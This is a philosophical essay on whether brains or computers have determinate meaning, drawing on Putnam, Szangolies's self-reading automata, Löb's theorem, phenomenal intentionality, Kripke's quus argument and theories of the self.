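The same problem arises inside a head. Suppose Clara's brain contained a state that amounted to the statement "in this brain, high voltage means 1". That state would be one more vehicle that needs interpreting. An observer who counted high voltages as 0 could read the statement's last symbol as 0 too, and the statement would then match the observer's reading.

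David Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood his opponents. They think that causes themselves, not sentences about causes, determine what a word refers to. On their view, if Paris is what leads people to say "Paris", the word refers to Paris whether or not anyone has a theory about that connection. This is a convincing defence of causal theories, but it doesn't help a mind that hopes to settle its own reading by making statements to itself. If a causal connection fixes what Clara's states mean, the inner statement is unnecessary, and if nothing fixes it, the statement's meaning is no more settled than that of the states it describes.

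### A gate with a register

We can test this on the three-band gate, which computes AND or OR depending on whether an observer groups middling voltages with low or high ones. Suppose an engineer adds a register that copies and stores the gate's output voltage. The register is a very simple inner reader, since its state records the gate's latest output.

| Inputs | Gate's output | Register | Only high as 1 | Middling and high as 1 |
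|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | high | output 1, record 1 | output 1, record 1 |
| high, low | middling | middling | output 0, record 0 | output 1, record 1 |
| middling, middling | middling | middling | output 0, record 0 | output 1, record 1 |
| low, low | low | low | output 0, record 0 | output 0, record 0 |

The other five settings also give a middling output and a middling record. The register correctly records the results of an AND gate under the first reading and of an OR gate under the second. An observer can't use the register to find out what the gate is really doing, because she has to interpret the register too.

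The register does rule out some combinations of readings. If an observer counted middling voltages as 0 in the gate but as 1 in the register, the register would be wrong in seven of the nine settings. Of the four ways to pair a grouping for the gate with a grouping for the register, only two make the register accurate. An inner record therefore constrains how the readings of two parts fit together, but it doesn't determine which number either part represents.

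A more elaborate reader doesn't change this. The engineer could add a second register that checks whether the first matches the gate, and a third that checks the second. An observer who changes the grouping in all of them together will find that every check still succeeds. If Shagrir is right that one device could support two minds, even a reader as complicated as a mind could itself be read in two ways.

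A cruder register does better at settling how to group the voltages. Suppose it has a single switch that goes up when the gate's output is high and stays down when the output is middling or low. If an observer counts middling outputs as 1, the register misses seven of them. So anyone who assumes that the register is accurate has a reason to group middling with low, which makes the gate an AND gate. But she can still count high voltages and the raised switch as 0 and everything else as 1. This swap turns AND into OR, as it did with the two-band gate, and the register again records every result correctly. An inner reader can settle the grouping by responding to some states in the same way, but it doesn't settle which group counts as 0 and which as 1.

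### Connecting the register to an arm

Wittgenstein's remark suggests looking at what a system does. Suppose the engineer connects the switch to a motor that raises an arm whenever the switch is up. Unlike a voltage in a circuit, the arm's movement doesn't seem to need a reading, because the arm goes up whatever anyone takes the movement to stand for.

The arm rises only when both inputs are high, so its movement shows which inputs matter. One observer says that the gate computes AND and that a 1 raises the arm, while another says that it computes OR and that a 0 raises the arm. Both expect the same movement in all nine settings. Their disagreement now looks like a matter of notation, because "the arm rises when both inputs are high" and "the arm stays down when at least one isn't" describe the same behaviour. As before, this satisfies a functionalist who cares only about causal organisation,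 but not one who thinks that the numbers matter to experience.

Egan and Shagrir disagree about how much more the outside world contributes. Shagrir described a gate that acts as an OR or an AND depending on which sensors an engineer connects to it. In the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the gate's own causal organisation determines how it reacts to a given voltage. The outside facts that matter are also causal, such as how pressing a sensor changes the voltage. They may support a description of what the gate's states represent, which Egan calls a gloss, but she doesn't think the gloss explains the behaviour or determines what the gate computes. If she is right, knowing that the register is connected to an arm can let us predict what will happen without showing us what any state is about.

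Szangolies, who proposed the lamp box, is more hopeful about action. He starts from the idea that an action pertains to whatever must be true for it to succeed, so reaching for an apple pertains to there being an apple within reach. In his replies to a review on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, he concedes that this leaves several candidates. Someone making apple sauce needs a working stove as well as an apple. He suggests also requiring that the candidate cause the person's inner state. A stove wouldn't cause that state. An oddly shaped pear might, but she couldn't make apple sauce from it. Only the apple would meet both conditions. He says the idea needs more work.

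He also sees a problem that better conditions wouldn't solve. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate when they heard a bell, a response that suits food and not bells. Szangolies thinks the bell therefore stands for food to Pavlov, who can see the connection, but not to the dog, which merely starts to salivate. Likewise, an engineer can see that the raised switch stands for pressure on both sensors, but nothing in the arm can. Szangolies thinks a state can mean something to the system that has it only if the state somehow interprets itself.

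### Where the instructions stop

Computers show that one kind of regress of interpreters ends. A program written in a language such as Python is run by another program, called an interpreter, which carries out each instruction. The interpreter is also a set of instructions, written in a code that suits the processor. There may be another layer or two below that, but eventually a pattern of voltages switches some transistors on and others off, and current flows through an adding circuit without any further program having to look up what the pattern means.

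The philosopher John Haugeland thought that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the instructions as meaningful. Müller disagrees, relying on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with it. A vending machine responds to a coin and a button, but nobody supposes that it understands the rule "one can per coin". Müller thinks a processor doesn't understand its instructions either.

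This supports Dennett's side of the argument with Searle, since instructions can work without anything understanding them. But in computing, to "interpret" a program means to carry it out, and carrying it out doesn't determine which digits are 0s and which are 1s. An observer could swap 0 and 1 in her reading of every level at once, as she did with the gate and the register, and the machine would run as before.

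Pineda (2019), in *The Mode of Computing*, argues that computers and brains differ importantly in who does the interpreting. A computer is separate from its interpreter, while in what he calls natural computing the two are the same individual. He adds that if the mind contains representations at all, they must need no further interpretation, because otherwise each interpretation would need another, without end. That is a fair statement of what a solution must do, but he does not say which feature of the brain does it.

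### A text that is both copied and obeyed

A state that interprets itself has to represent itself, which seems to lead to another regress. A perfectly detailed map of England, lying on the ground in England, would have to include a picture of the map, which would include a smaller picture of the map, and so on. A state that represented everything about itself would likewise have to represent the fact that it represents itself.

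Programmers have a way around this. Consider the following instruction:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who obeys this instruction will write out an exact copy of it. She copies the words inside the quotation marks twice, once as they stand and once with quotation marks around them. The instruction doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, because the quoted words supply both halves of the result. A program that prints its own code, called a quine after the philosopher W. V. Quine, uses the same trick.

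A program can also examine the copy before printing it. Szangolies wrote one that counts the characters in its own code, checks whether the code includes a question mark, and uses the results to print a correct statement about whether it will produce a copy of itself. The program therefore has accurate information about its own behaviour. He cautions that a program with access to its own code doesn't thereby know itself, just as a program that prints "Socrates is mortal" doesn't thereby believe it. The program is also only a string of symbols until some other machine runs it.

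The mathematician John von Neumann had designed something that needs no other machine. He wanted to know how an automaton could reproduce. An old theory, preformationism, held that each organism contains a tiny version of its offspring, which must then contain a tinier version of its own offspring, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this with an automaton made of cells on a grid, where each cell changes according to the states of its neighbours. It has four parts:

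- The constructor builds whatever a tape describes.
- The copier duplicates a tape, whatever the tape describes.
- The supervisor switches on the constructor and the copier in turn.
- The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the supervisor.

To reproduce, the automaton first follows the instructions on its tape, and the constructor builds a new constructor, copier and supervisor. It then copies the tape and gives the copy to the new automaton, which can now reproduce too. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, copying it when they divide and following it as instructions for making proteins.

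In *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) accept that a finite system can contain a description of itself, supplied by something else, and use it to simulate itself. But they argue that a system can't in general obtain such a description by inspecting itself, partly because no procedure can work out the rule behind every system's behaviour. Their argument rules out only a general method for systems to discover their own descriptions. Some systems can do so, since in 1977 Richard Laing published designs for automata that reproduce by inspecting themselves.

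### Symbols that read themselves

Szangolies proposes that the brain contains something like von Neumann's automaton, made of neural activity instead of cells on a grid. In his theory, one pattern means to another whatever it causes the other to build, so an ordinary pattern needs a second pattern to read it. But the automaton's tape causes the automaton to build a copy of itself, so the whole pattern means itself to itself, without an outside reader.

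The pattern has to change to be about anything other than itself. When Clara sees an apple, signals from her eyes add to the tape, and the apple shapes part of the next automaton. That automaton can then build other patterns, such as one in the motor cortex that makes her reach out. Szangolies thinks this is how a pattern that begins by representing itself can come to represent the world and guide Clara's actions.

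He applies the theory to the lamp box. Suppose Clara's tape contains a list that pairs "up" and "lit" with 1, and "down" and "dark" with 0. She will then take the box to be adding. If the pairs are reversed, she will take it to compute *x* + *y* + 1. If she wants a switch to stand for 1, she will put it up with the first list and down with the second. Her behaviour can therefore depend on which list she has, whereas the register's behaviour was the same under both readings.

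But an observer can still read either tape in two ways, even though the tapes are physically different. She can swap 0 and 1 in her reading of both the box and the first tape. The list on the tape then pairs "up" with 0, which matches her reading of the box, so when Clara puts the switch up, the observer will say Clara wanted it to stand for 0. The tape has the same weakness as the register, although it belongs to a system that can copy and modify itself.

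Szangolies recognises that an agent can't settle what it computes just by running a self-printing program, because whether it is running that program is itself a question about how to read it. He explained on the forum of FQXi, an institute that funds research on basic questions in physics, that he doesn't regard his model as mainly computational. He cares about the pattern, which is physically real, like the firing of neurons. This is a reasonable way to stop the regress, since building something is a physical process that happens without a reader, as the raising of the arm does. But it doesn't help a computational functionalist, because the physical process would then explain what she wanted the computation to explain.

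A critic on the same forum thought that Szangolies had confused the problem of how a system can use its representations without an inner reader with the problem of how a representation refers to one thing and not another, including how it can be mistaken. The critic thought that the model addressed only the first. Szangolies replied that the problems can't usefully be separated, because the inner reader appears only when we try to explain reference by means of inner representations. The device with the gate and the register supports the critic, because it needs no inner reader but can still be read in two ways. Szangolies agreed with the reviewer at Conscious Entities that his account doesn't escape the problem of too many possible meanings.

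### From a rule about action to a belief

In a later version of the theory, Szangolies uses mathematical logic to explain how a pattern that represents itself can have beliefs about the world. He supposes that the automaton acts only when it can prove that acting will achieve its goal. It can construct such proofs because its tape gives it access to its own description.

Let *p* stand for "the automaton makes Clara reach for the apple", and let *G* stand for "Clara gets food". The rule is:

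*p* if and only if the automaton can prove that (if *p*, then *G*).

The rule is self-referential, because *p* appears on both sides. But a theorem about the logic of provability guarantees that a condition of this kind is equivalent to one that doesn't mention *p* on the right. Here the equivalent condition is:

*p* if and only if the automaton can prove that *G*.

The automaton acts exactly when it can prove *G*. If it can prove *G*, it can also prove "if *p*, then *G*", so by its rule it acts. Conversely, suppose it acts. By its rule, it must be able to prove "if *p*, then *G*". It can also prove that it has such a proof, and because it can reason about its own rule, it can prove *p*. From *p* and "if *p*, then *G*", it can prove *G*.

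So a rule about the automaton's own action is equivalent to a condition about food. Szangolies takes this condition to be the belief behind the action. When the automaton makes Clara reach for the apple, it counts as believing that the apple is there and will feed her. She may never have put this belief into words, just as people eat apples without first telling themselves that apples are nutritious.

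The logic is sound, but it proves less than he hopes. *G* is a formula on the tape, and every step above would still hold if it meant "Clara gets warm". The theorem shows that the self-reference can drop out, leaving a formula about the goal, but it doesn't explain how the formula came to concern food, which is the question Putnam's argument raises. The final condition also doesn't mention how Clara reaches the goal, so by itself it can't distinguish a belief about an apple from a belief about a pear that would feed her equally well.

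### Why the regress comes back

In Szangolies's theory, a change of mind happens when an automaton builds a modified successor. The automaton's own rule allows this only if it can prove that building the successor will serve its goal. Because the successor will also act on what it proves, the automaton has to prove that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. If the two reason in the same way, the automaton has to prove that everything it proves is true.

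In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove, for every statement *S*, that if *S* has a proof in the system, then *S* is true. If the system can prove this for a particular *S*, it can already prove *S*.

Let *S* be "if Clara jumps off this cliff, she will get food". If an automaton could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove *S*, and by its own rule it would make her jump. It could prove the same about any other action, and also that 0 equals 1. A consistent automaton therefore can't prove that everything proved by a successor that reasons as well as it does is true, so it can't approve such a successor.

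In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an AI system could justify building an improved version of itself, and met this difficulty, which they called the Löbian obstacle. One way round it is to let the parent reason in a stronger system, with an extra axiom that the successor's system can be trusted. But the parent was once a successor too, so its own parent needed a still stronger system. Szangolies points out that this is the homunculus regress in a new form, with a more powerful reasoner required behind every reasoner instead of a reader behind every reader. Clara will change her mind only a finite number of times, so a finite series of systems might be enough for her. But she would be able to prove less after every change, and we would still have to explain how she started with such a strong system.

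Löb's obstacle disappears if one brain state simply causes the next, as in a processor, and nobody has to certify a thought before having it. But this also removes the step that was supposed to produce beliefs. The theorem turned a rule about action into a condition about food only because the rule concerned what the automaton could prove. If the automaton's actions merely follow from its physical state, the theorem does not apply.

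Szangolies tries to keep the rule and avoid the regress. He says that the automaton only has to have the belief that licenses its successor. It doesn't have to prove that it has the belief, just as a car can be red without proving it. In his view, whether the automaton has the belief depends on intrinsic properties that no formal description can capture, which he identifies with the felt qualities of conscious experience.

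## Could conscious experience settle what a mind's states mean?

Szangolies uses felt experience to stop his regress, but other philosophers had already turned to experience for a simpler reason. When Clara bites into an apple, she seems to taste the apple directly, without first interpreting a meaningless signal. If experience is already about something, a conscious mind needs no interpreter, and what Clara experiences might show whether Ruth or Omar is right about her brain.

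Philosophers say a mental state has intentionality when it is about something, a sense unrelated to intending to act. Many of them once treated intentionality as separate from consciousness. They thought that a pain is felt but is not about anything, and that having a belief about something does not feel like anything. Searle and his successors deny that the two are separate.

### Meaning that comes with the feeling

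Lois Lane admires Superman but not Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Her thoughts present him in two ways, and Searle calls the way a state presents its object its aspectual shape. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs his argument, only consciousness can determine an aspectual shape, and no facts about unconscious neurons or their causes and effects do so. An unconscious state therefore has content only if it is a disposition to have a conscious one. On this view, Clara's belief that there is milk in the fridge is about milk while she sleeps because she could wake up and consciously think so.

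Searle concluded that the states of early vision, which nobody can bring to consciousness, represent nothing. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already includes consciousness. Searle has assumed his conclusion if the term means how a thing seems to a conscious subject. If it means only that a system can represent one thing in two ways, unconscious machinery might do that too. For example, a newspaper's database could hold separate files on Superman and Clark Kent without connecting them. But the files get their subject matter from the journalists who fill them in, so the example is only a partial reply to Searle.

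Horgan and Tienson (2002) begin with perception. Suppose Clara sees a picture hanging crooked, and another creature, perhaps a brain in a vat with no picture in front of it, has an experience that feels exactly the same. The creature's experience would be inaccurate, but like Clara's, it would be accurate only if there were a crooked picture there. Horgan and Tienson infer that the feel of an experience fixes a kind of content by itself, which they call phenomenal intentionality.

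Horgan and Tienson extend this to thought, using an example from W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so pointing can't show which of the two a speaker's word stands for. Horgan and Tienson answer that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about collections of rabbit parts. They argue that the difference goes beyond inner words, since a cook may reach for a tool in a cupboard, with a definite thought about where it is, while all her words go into a conversation. The experience can also change while the words stay the same, as when someone hears "Time flies" first as a proverb and then as an order to time insects in a race.

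If defenders of phenomenal intentionality are right, experience could rule out some readings of a brain. Suppose Clara consciously thinks of the number 5, and an investigator finds the neural state that carries the thought. Ruth's labels make that state stand for 5 and Omar's make it stand for 2⁵, or 32, so Omar is wrong about this state. But most of Clara's neural states carry no conscious thought. For example, she has no conscious experience of what the cells that compare the images from her two eyes are doing, and defenders of phenomenal intentionality disagree about whether such states have any content. Leaving the readings of these states unsettled matters little to a functionalist about experience, who mainly needs correct readings of conscious states.

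The evidence for the view is mostly introspective. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that feelings could determine contents only if the two varied together in a way that Horgan and Tienson haven't established. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, considers earlier claims that experience removes indeterminacy "largely programmatic" and tries to improve on them with cases from perception. For instance, an even grid of dots can switch between looking like rows and looking like columns, depending on how the viewer attends to it. Here a change in feel does seem to bring a change in content. But attending differently also changes the brain, so the example doesn't show that experience settles anything the physical facts leave open.

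Defenders of the argument from rabbits often imagine a Martian who knows every physical fact about Earth and still can't tell whether people are thinking of rabbits or of rabbit parts. They conclude that experience must settle it. But if the physical facts settled what people experience, and their experience settled what they were thinking of, the Martian could work it out. So the argument works only if the physical facts don't settle what people experience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Pautz objects to the argument on related grounds in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content*. A physicalist can still believe in phenomenal intentionality, but she has to give up the Martian argument. She has to accept that some physical fact favours rabbits, though nobody has yet identified it.

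### A headache for every plus sign

In 1982 Saul Kripke published an argument, drawn from Wittgenstein, that no feeling could determine what a person means. Suppose Clara has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

| Problem | Clara's answer so far | If she means plus | If she means quus |
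|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 + 31 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | none yet | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he is asking what fact about Clara makes it true that she meant plus, not how she can be certain that she did. Her past answers fit both rules, and any instruction she gave herself would need interpreting in turn. Kripke argued that her dispositions don't settle what she meant, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition shows what Clara will say rather than what she ought to say.

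Kripke then asks whether a feeling could settle what someone means by the plus sign. Suppose Clara gets a special headache whenever she thinks of the sign. She can't tell from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5, and a subtler feeling seems no better. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, regards this part of the argument as beyond dispute, and shows that the rest applies to symbols in the brain as well as to words. Other thoughts can't give an inner symbol its meaning without a regress, and the feelings that accompany it can't give it meaning either.

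Horgan and Tienson can answer that a headache merely accompanies a thought, whereas they are talking about what it is like to think the thought itself. Kripke discussed a similar proposal, on which meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state that cannot be explained in other terms. He admitted that it "may in a sense be irrefutable", but he found it mysterious that a state of a finite mind could determine the answers to infinitely many sums. Boghossian defends a view on which meaning is real and irreducible, so the proposal is not desperate. But it no longer bases meaning on what thinking feels like, as a defender of phenomenal intentionality must.

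The rabbit case favors that defender, because someone who thinks about parts has parts in mind, but quus is a harder case. A person who meant quus would have a different experience from Clara's if she thought about the exception for large numbers every time she added. But if neither woman had ever thought about large numbers, it's difficult to say what would feel different when each of them wrote 2 + 3 = 5.

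### Knowing only the pattern

Even if feelings don't contain a rule for every sum, a mind might use them to tell which of several matching patterns is in front of it. Szangolies approaches this idea through an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928.

Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that we perceive only the effects of physical things. Russell concluded that we can infer only the structure of the things themselves, meaning the pattern of relations among them. If Clara sees three lights, and the first looks brighter than the second and the second brighter than the third, she can infer that some relation ranks their causes in the same order, but not what that relation is.

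Newman replied that she learns almost nothing from this, because any three objects stand in such a relation. In logic, a relation among objects is just a set of ordered pairs, so the pairs (cup, spoon), (cup, moon) and (spoon, moon) form a relation that ranks a cup first, a spoon second and the moon third. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible relations. Six of these rank the objects from first to last.

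The recipe works for any structure. Let *R* be a relation on some collection of things, and let *f* match those things one to one with the members of another collection. Define a new relation *R*′ as follows:

*R*′ holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) exactly when *R* holds between *x* and *y*.

The second collection now has the same structure as the first, whatever its members are. If we knew only the world's structure, we could discover nothing about it except how many things it contains.

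This is very close to Putnam's argument about the rock, which also produced a match by listing the rock's states and grouping them as needed. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out the resemblance in 1996. One reply to both arguments is that only some relations count. Brightness is a real physical relation, but the list that ranks the cup above the spoon is not. Similarly, a rock's successive states lack the causal links that a program requires.

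A smaller version of the difficulty remains after this reply, because the lamp box's real causal links don't determine which numbers its states stand for. Szangolies's claim that a physical system fixes at most the structure of a computation is therefore related to Newman's.

### Feeling as the missing ingredient

A common answer to Newman is that we know more than structure, because experience acquaints us directly with some qualities. Szangolies illustrates this with an evenly blue wall lit by a single bulb opposite its centre. Points nearer the centre look brighter, so points of equal brightness form rings. Countless artificial relations would sort the points into the same rings, but Clara doesn't have to pick brightness out from among them, because she sees it directly.

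Szangolies takes felt qualities to be intrinsic properties, which a thing has in itself rather than through its relations to other things. To explain what they contribute, he borrows a comparison from the philosopher William Seager. Suppose a mathematician writes down a few axioms: there is a first item, every item has exactly one next item, no two items have the same next item, and nothing comes before the first. These are true of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but also of 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The axioms don't determine which series she means, but she knows. Szangolies thinks a physical description of a brain is like the axioms, and felt qualities are like the particular things the axioms are true of.

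Clara's brain might contain either of two lists, which pair the lamp box's switch positions with digits in opposite ways. Both lists fit the same structural description. Felt qualities determine which list she actually has, and so make it true that she takes the box to be adding.

Szangolies also argues that no computation could do this selecting, because it would need a reading of its own and the regress would return. He concludes that anything that ends the regress must lie outside computation, and that no theory will ever fully explain experience, because theories describe only structure. On his account, feelings still affect what people do, since they help determine which thought comes next.

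If something must select the correct reading of a brain, the argument that computation can't do it is good. The argument that feelings do it is much weaker. The high and low voltages in Clara's brain already differ physically, but that difference gives no reason to pair one of them rather than the other with 1. If each voltage also has its own felt quality, an observer can still pair either quality with 1. Feelings settle the pairing only if one of the two qualities is already an experience of 1. Horgan and Tienson would have to show that it is, and Kripke doubted it.

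Brightness is a better case for Szangolies, because experiences of intensity have a direction. A brighter light looks like more of something, and a louder sound seems like more. That could rule out a reading that swapped bright and dark throughout Clara's visual system. But it wouldn't show whether Ruth's or Omar's reading is correct, because Ruth's 1, 2 and 3 and Omar's 2, 4 and 8 rise together.

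A comparison with mathematics can also support the opposite view. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, points out that mathematicians can build the number 3 out of different sets, any of which will serve as 3 if it stands in the right relations to the others. He thinks that some physical state likewise serves as red in a person's mind by playing the role of red, and that a suitable computer could have a state that plays the same role. Rapaport believes in felt qualities, or qualia, but in his theory they occupy places in a structure and play no part in determining it. One problem is that two people could have the same structure with different occupants, so that one person's red felt like the other's green. What red is like then seems to depend on the occupant, which the computation does not determine.

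### What fixes what?

Shagrir holds that what a system's states represent helps to determine which computation it performs. If experience in turn determines what a brain's states represent, then a functionalist who says that the computation determines the experience gives a circular account.

The circle leaves a computational theory of consciousness with a dilemma:

- If Clara's experience depends on which computation her brain carries out, she has no definite experience until something has settled the computation. Her experience can't be what settles it.
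- If her experience does settle the computation, it has its character independently of the computation. Something beyond computation is then at work in her consciousness.

Szangolies and Lerchner accept the second option. Lerchner thinks that computation presupposes a conscious mapmaker. Functionalists who accept the first option need something other than experience to select the correct reading, such as integrated information theory's rule about causal power. Those who tie experience to the causal organisation that all relabellings share don't have to choose labels, so they face the dilemma only over rival groupings.

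A functionalist might hope that computation and experience determine each other. Mutual dependence isn't always a fallacy. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 together determine that *x* is 6 and *y* is 4, although neither equation gives either number alone. Perhaps Clara's brain carries out whichever computation would produce an experience that matches that computation. If we suppose that she could feel the difference between adding and multiplying, this gives the following candidates.

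| Computation | Experience it would produce | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | As of adding | Yes |
| Multiplying | As of multiplying | Yes |
| None in particular | None | Yes |

All three rows are consistent, so the loop doesn't determine which one is correct, just as any number satisfies the pair of equations *x* = *y* and *y* = *x*. If the physical facts don't favour Ruth's labels over Omar's, then relabelling any consistent pair of computation and experience produces another consistent pair. A functionalist could rule out the second row if only one reading gave Clara a mind. The third row would remain, and the loop still wouldn't explain why Clara is conscious.

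Spreading the loop over time removes the circularity. Clara's experience this morning could help fix what her brain states mean this afternoon, just as her decision on Monday fixed what the knot in her handkerchief meant on Tuesday. But when she had her first experience, in infancy or before, there was no earlier one to help fix what her brain states meant.

On another view, neither consciousness nor content comes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that reduces consciousness to content is incompatible with one that reduces content to consciousness, but a philosopher can consistently hold that certain conscious states and contentful states are the same states. This view avoids circularity. But even if an experience of adding is identical to a state about sums, we can't tell from that identity which of Clara's neural states it is, or why.

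### Thoughts about one's own states

Some theories make self-interpretation part of consciousness. A driver deep in conversation may stop at a red light and notice only afterwards that she has stopped. She must have seen the light, but perhaps not consciously. On the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order theory, her seeing is conscious only if she also has a suitable thought that she is seeing a red light. That thought is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious too, she would need another thought about it, and so on.

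The two states may not match. If the driver's visual state represents green while her thought is that she sees red, then on Rosenthal's view it will be for her as if she sees red. Others find it odd that a thought about a state that doesn't exist could be enough for an experience. Self-representational theories, which Uriah Kriegel defends, avoid this by combining the two. A conscious state represents both the red light and itself, so the state it represents must exist.

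Both kinds of theory define consciousness by what states represent, so they assume that the states have settled content. But relabelling the gate and its register together left every record correct. Similarly, suppose one reading of the driver's brain makes her visual state stand for red and another makes it stand for blue. Each reading can assign the matching colour to her thought about that state, so the thought is correct either way. Combining the two states into one that represents itself doesn't settle the content. The state's relation to itself may be fixed, since it is the same state under every reading, but whether it represents itself as seeing red or blue still depends on the reading.

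Defenders of these theories can't say that consciousness gives states their content, since on their view consciousness consists partly of content. They can look for the source of content in evolutionary history or in causal links to the world, but then they face the difficulties those proposals had with labels. Relations among the brain's own states are also a doubtful source. Woodward, who thinks that content rests on experience, argues that such relations can't explain why our thoughts have determinate content.

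Campero and colleagues find a related constraint in the literature on gates that compute AND under one labelling and OR under another. A theory of consciousness may face a problem if it relies on representations but not on anything downstream that uses them. Higher-order theories do better than many others, because the driver's thought responds to her visual state and so is a kind of user. That thought could settle how the state's values are grouped, as the single-switch register did for the gate. But her thought also needs a user, and the chain of users leads out through her speech and movements, whereas experience seems to be private.

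### Doing without determinate meaning

All these attempts assume that Clara's states have one correct meaning, which Dennett denied. His coin machine accepted quarters in the United States and quarter-balboas in Panama with no change to its mechanism. In 1987 he argued that people are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the machine's owner. We say what someone believes by finding the beliefs and desires that best make sense of her behaviour. Dennett thought that when two interpretations do this equally well, no deeper fact inside her makes one of them right.

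Horgan and Tienson think it obvious that they are thinking of rabbits and not of rabbit parts. Dennett can reply that an interpreter who takes "rabbit" to stand for rabbit parts will also take "I am thinking of rabbits" to be about rabbit parts, so the report will be true on her interpretation. He didn't believe in felt qualities as philosophers usually describe them, so he would regard the sense that a meaning is definite as one more thing for psychology to explain.

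He also thought that serious indeterminacy would be rare. It is possible but very difficult to compose a tiny crossword with two complete sets of answers that fit the clues, and a full-sized one would be harder still. A person's life supplies far more clues than a crossword, which is a good reason to expect that nobody will find a reading on which Clara's thoughts about rabbits are really about the Roman Empire. The argument is less relevant to systematic relabellings, which are designed to satisfy every clue.

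Dennett's position suits a functionalist who thinks labels make no difference to experience. She can allow that Clara's states have several equally good interpretations and that Clara feels the same under all of them. A higher-order theorist can't accept both claims so easily, because she thinks that what an experience is like depends on what a thought represents. If the driver's thought could be interpreted equally well as representing red or blue, there would be no fact about which colour the driver consciously saw.

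## What kind of self could read its own states, and how reliably?

On David Rosenthal's higher-order theory, the driver at the traffic light consciously sees red only if she also thinks that she herself is seeing red. The word "herself" matters. Suppose Clara is lying in a brain scanner beside a screen that shows activity in an area of her brain linked to fear, but a technician has mistakenly told her that it shows the brain of the patient next door. She watches the line climb and thinks, "That patient is frightened." She is right that the line shows fear, but she doesn't realise that the fear is her own. When the technician corrects the mistake, she realises that she is frightened and starts to breathe more slowly.

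So Clara's states can produce an accurate reading of themselves without her having read herself in the full sense, because she also has to take the states as hers. The register that stored the three-band gate's output did nothing like this, and a visitor's voltmeter on the same wire would have recorded the same voltages.

### The shopper with the torn sack

In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry circled a counter. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to fix the sack in his own trolley.

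Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and since he was that shopper, the belief was about him. But he stopped only when he thought, "I am making a mess." Even with a more specific belief, that the only bearded philosopher in the shop was making a mess, he could have walked on if he hadn't known that he was that philosopher. Perry called "I" an essential indexical. An indexical is a word, such as "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry thought "I" was essential because no description could replace it in explaining why he stopped.

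The thought "I am making a mess" differs from the others because it makes a shopper reach for his own sack. Perry later argued that some thoughts can be about a thing without containing any symbol for it. He imagined people in an isolated place, Z-land, who never travel, never hear from anyone elsewhere and have no name for where they live. When one of them says "It's raining", the remark is about the weather in Z-land, although no word in it stands for Z-land. They don't need such a word because they never deal with any other weather. Similarly, the gate's register connects to only one gate, so nothing in it has to indicate which gate it is tracking. Perhaps a creature needs to mark states as its own only when it also keeps track of other creatures' states, as Clara did with the patient next door.

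Jenann Ismael's 2007 book *The Situated Self* approaches selfhood through maps. A lost visitor has to find her own position on a city map before she can use it to get around. A phone does this for her by moving a dot across the map as she walks and starting its directions from that dot. If the map also shows ten friends as identical dots, hers is the one that moves when she does and that the directions start from. Someone who read every 0 in the phone's memory as a 1, and every 1 as a 0, would still find exactly one entry with this role.

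This partly helps a mind that reads itself. Whether an inner state concerns Clara or the patient next door can depend on how she acquires it and what she does with it, and relabelling doesn't change those facts. But determining whose state it is doesn't determine everything it represents. Even if the dot is definitely hers, an observer can read the stored number as its distance from either the western or the eastern edge of the map.

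### A simulator with its own pilot

In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that nobody has ever been or had a self, and that people have only a model of one. In his view, a human brain contains a model of the whole organism, including its posture, feelings and thoughts. The person ordinarily can't recognise it as a model, so she takes what it represents to be herself. Metzinger compares the brain to a flight simulator that simulates the pilot along with the landscape.

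If he is right, the sense that something is mine depends on evidence and can go wrong. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each participant's left hand behind a screen, put a rubber hand in view, and stroked the hidden hand and the rubber hand with paintbrushes at the same time. Many participants came to feel the touch where they saw the rubber hand, and said the rubber hand seemed to be their own.

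In Metzinger's account, the pilot is part of the simulation, so no little person has to sit in Locke's dark room watching it. But the self-model is a representation, so something must make it a model of Clara, and of Clara frightened rather than calm. Its role in steering her body can make it a model of her, just as the phone's directions settled which dot was whose. Calling it a self-model doesn't answer the familiar question about content, which here is whether it represents fear or calm.

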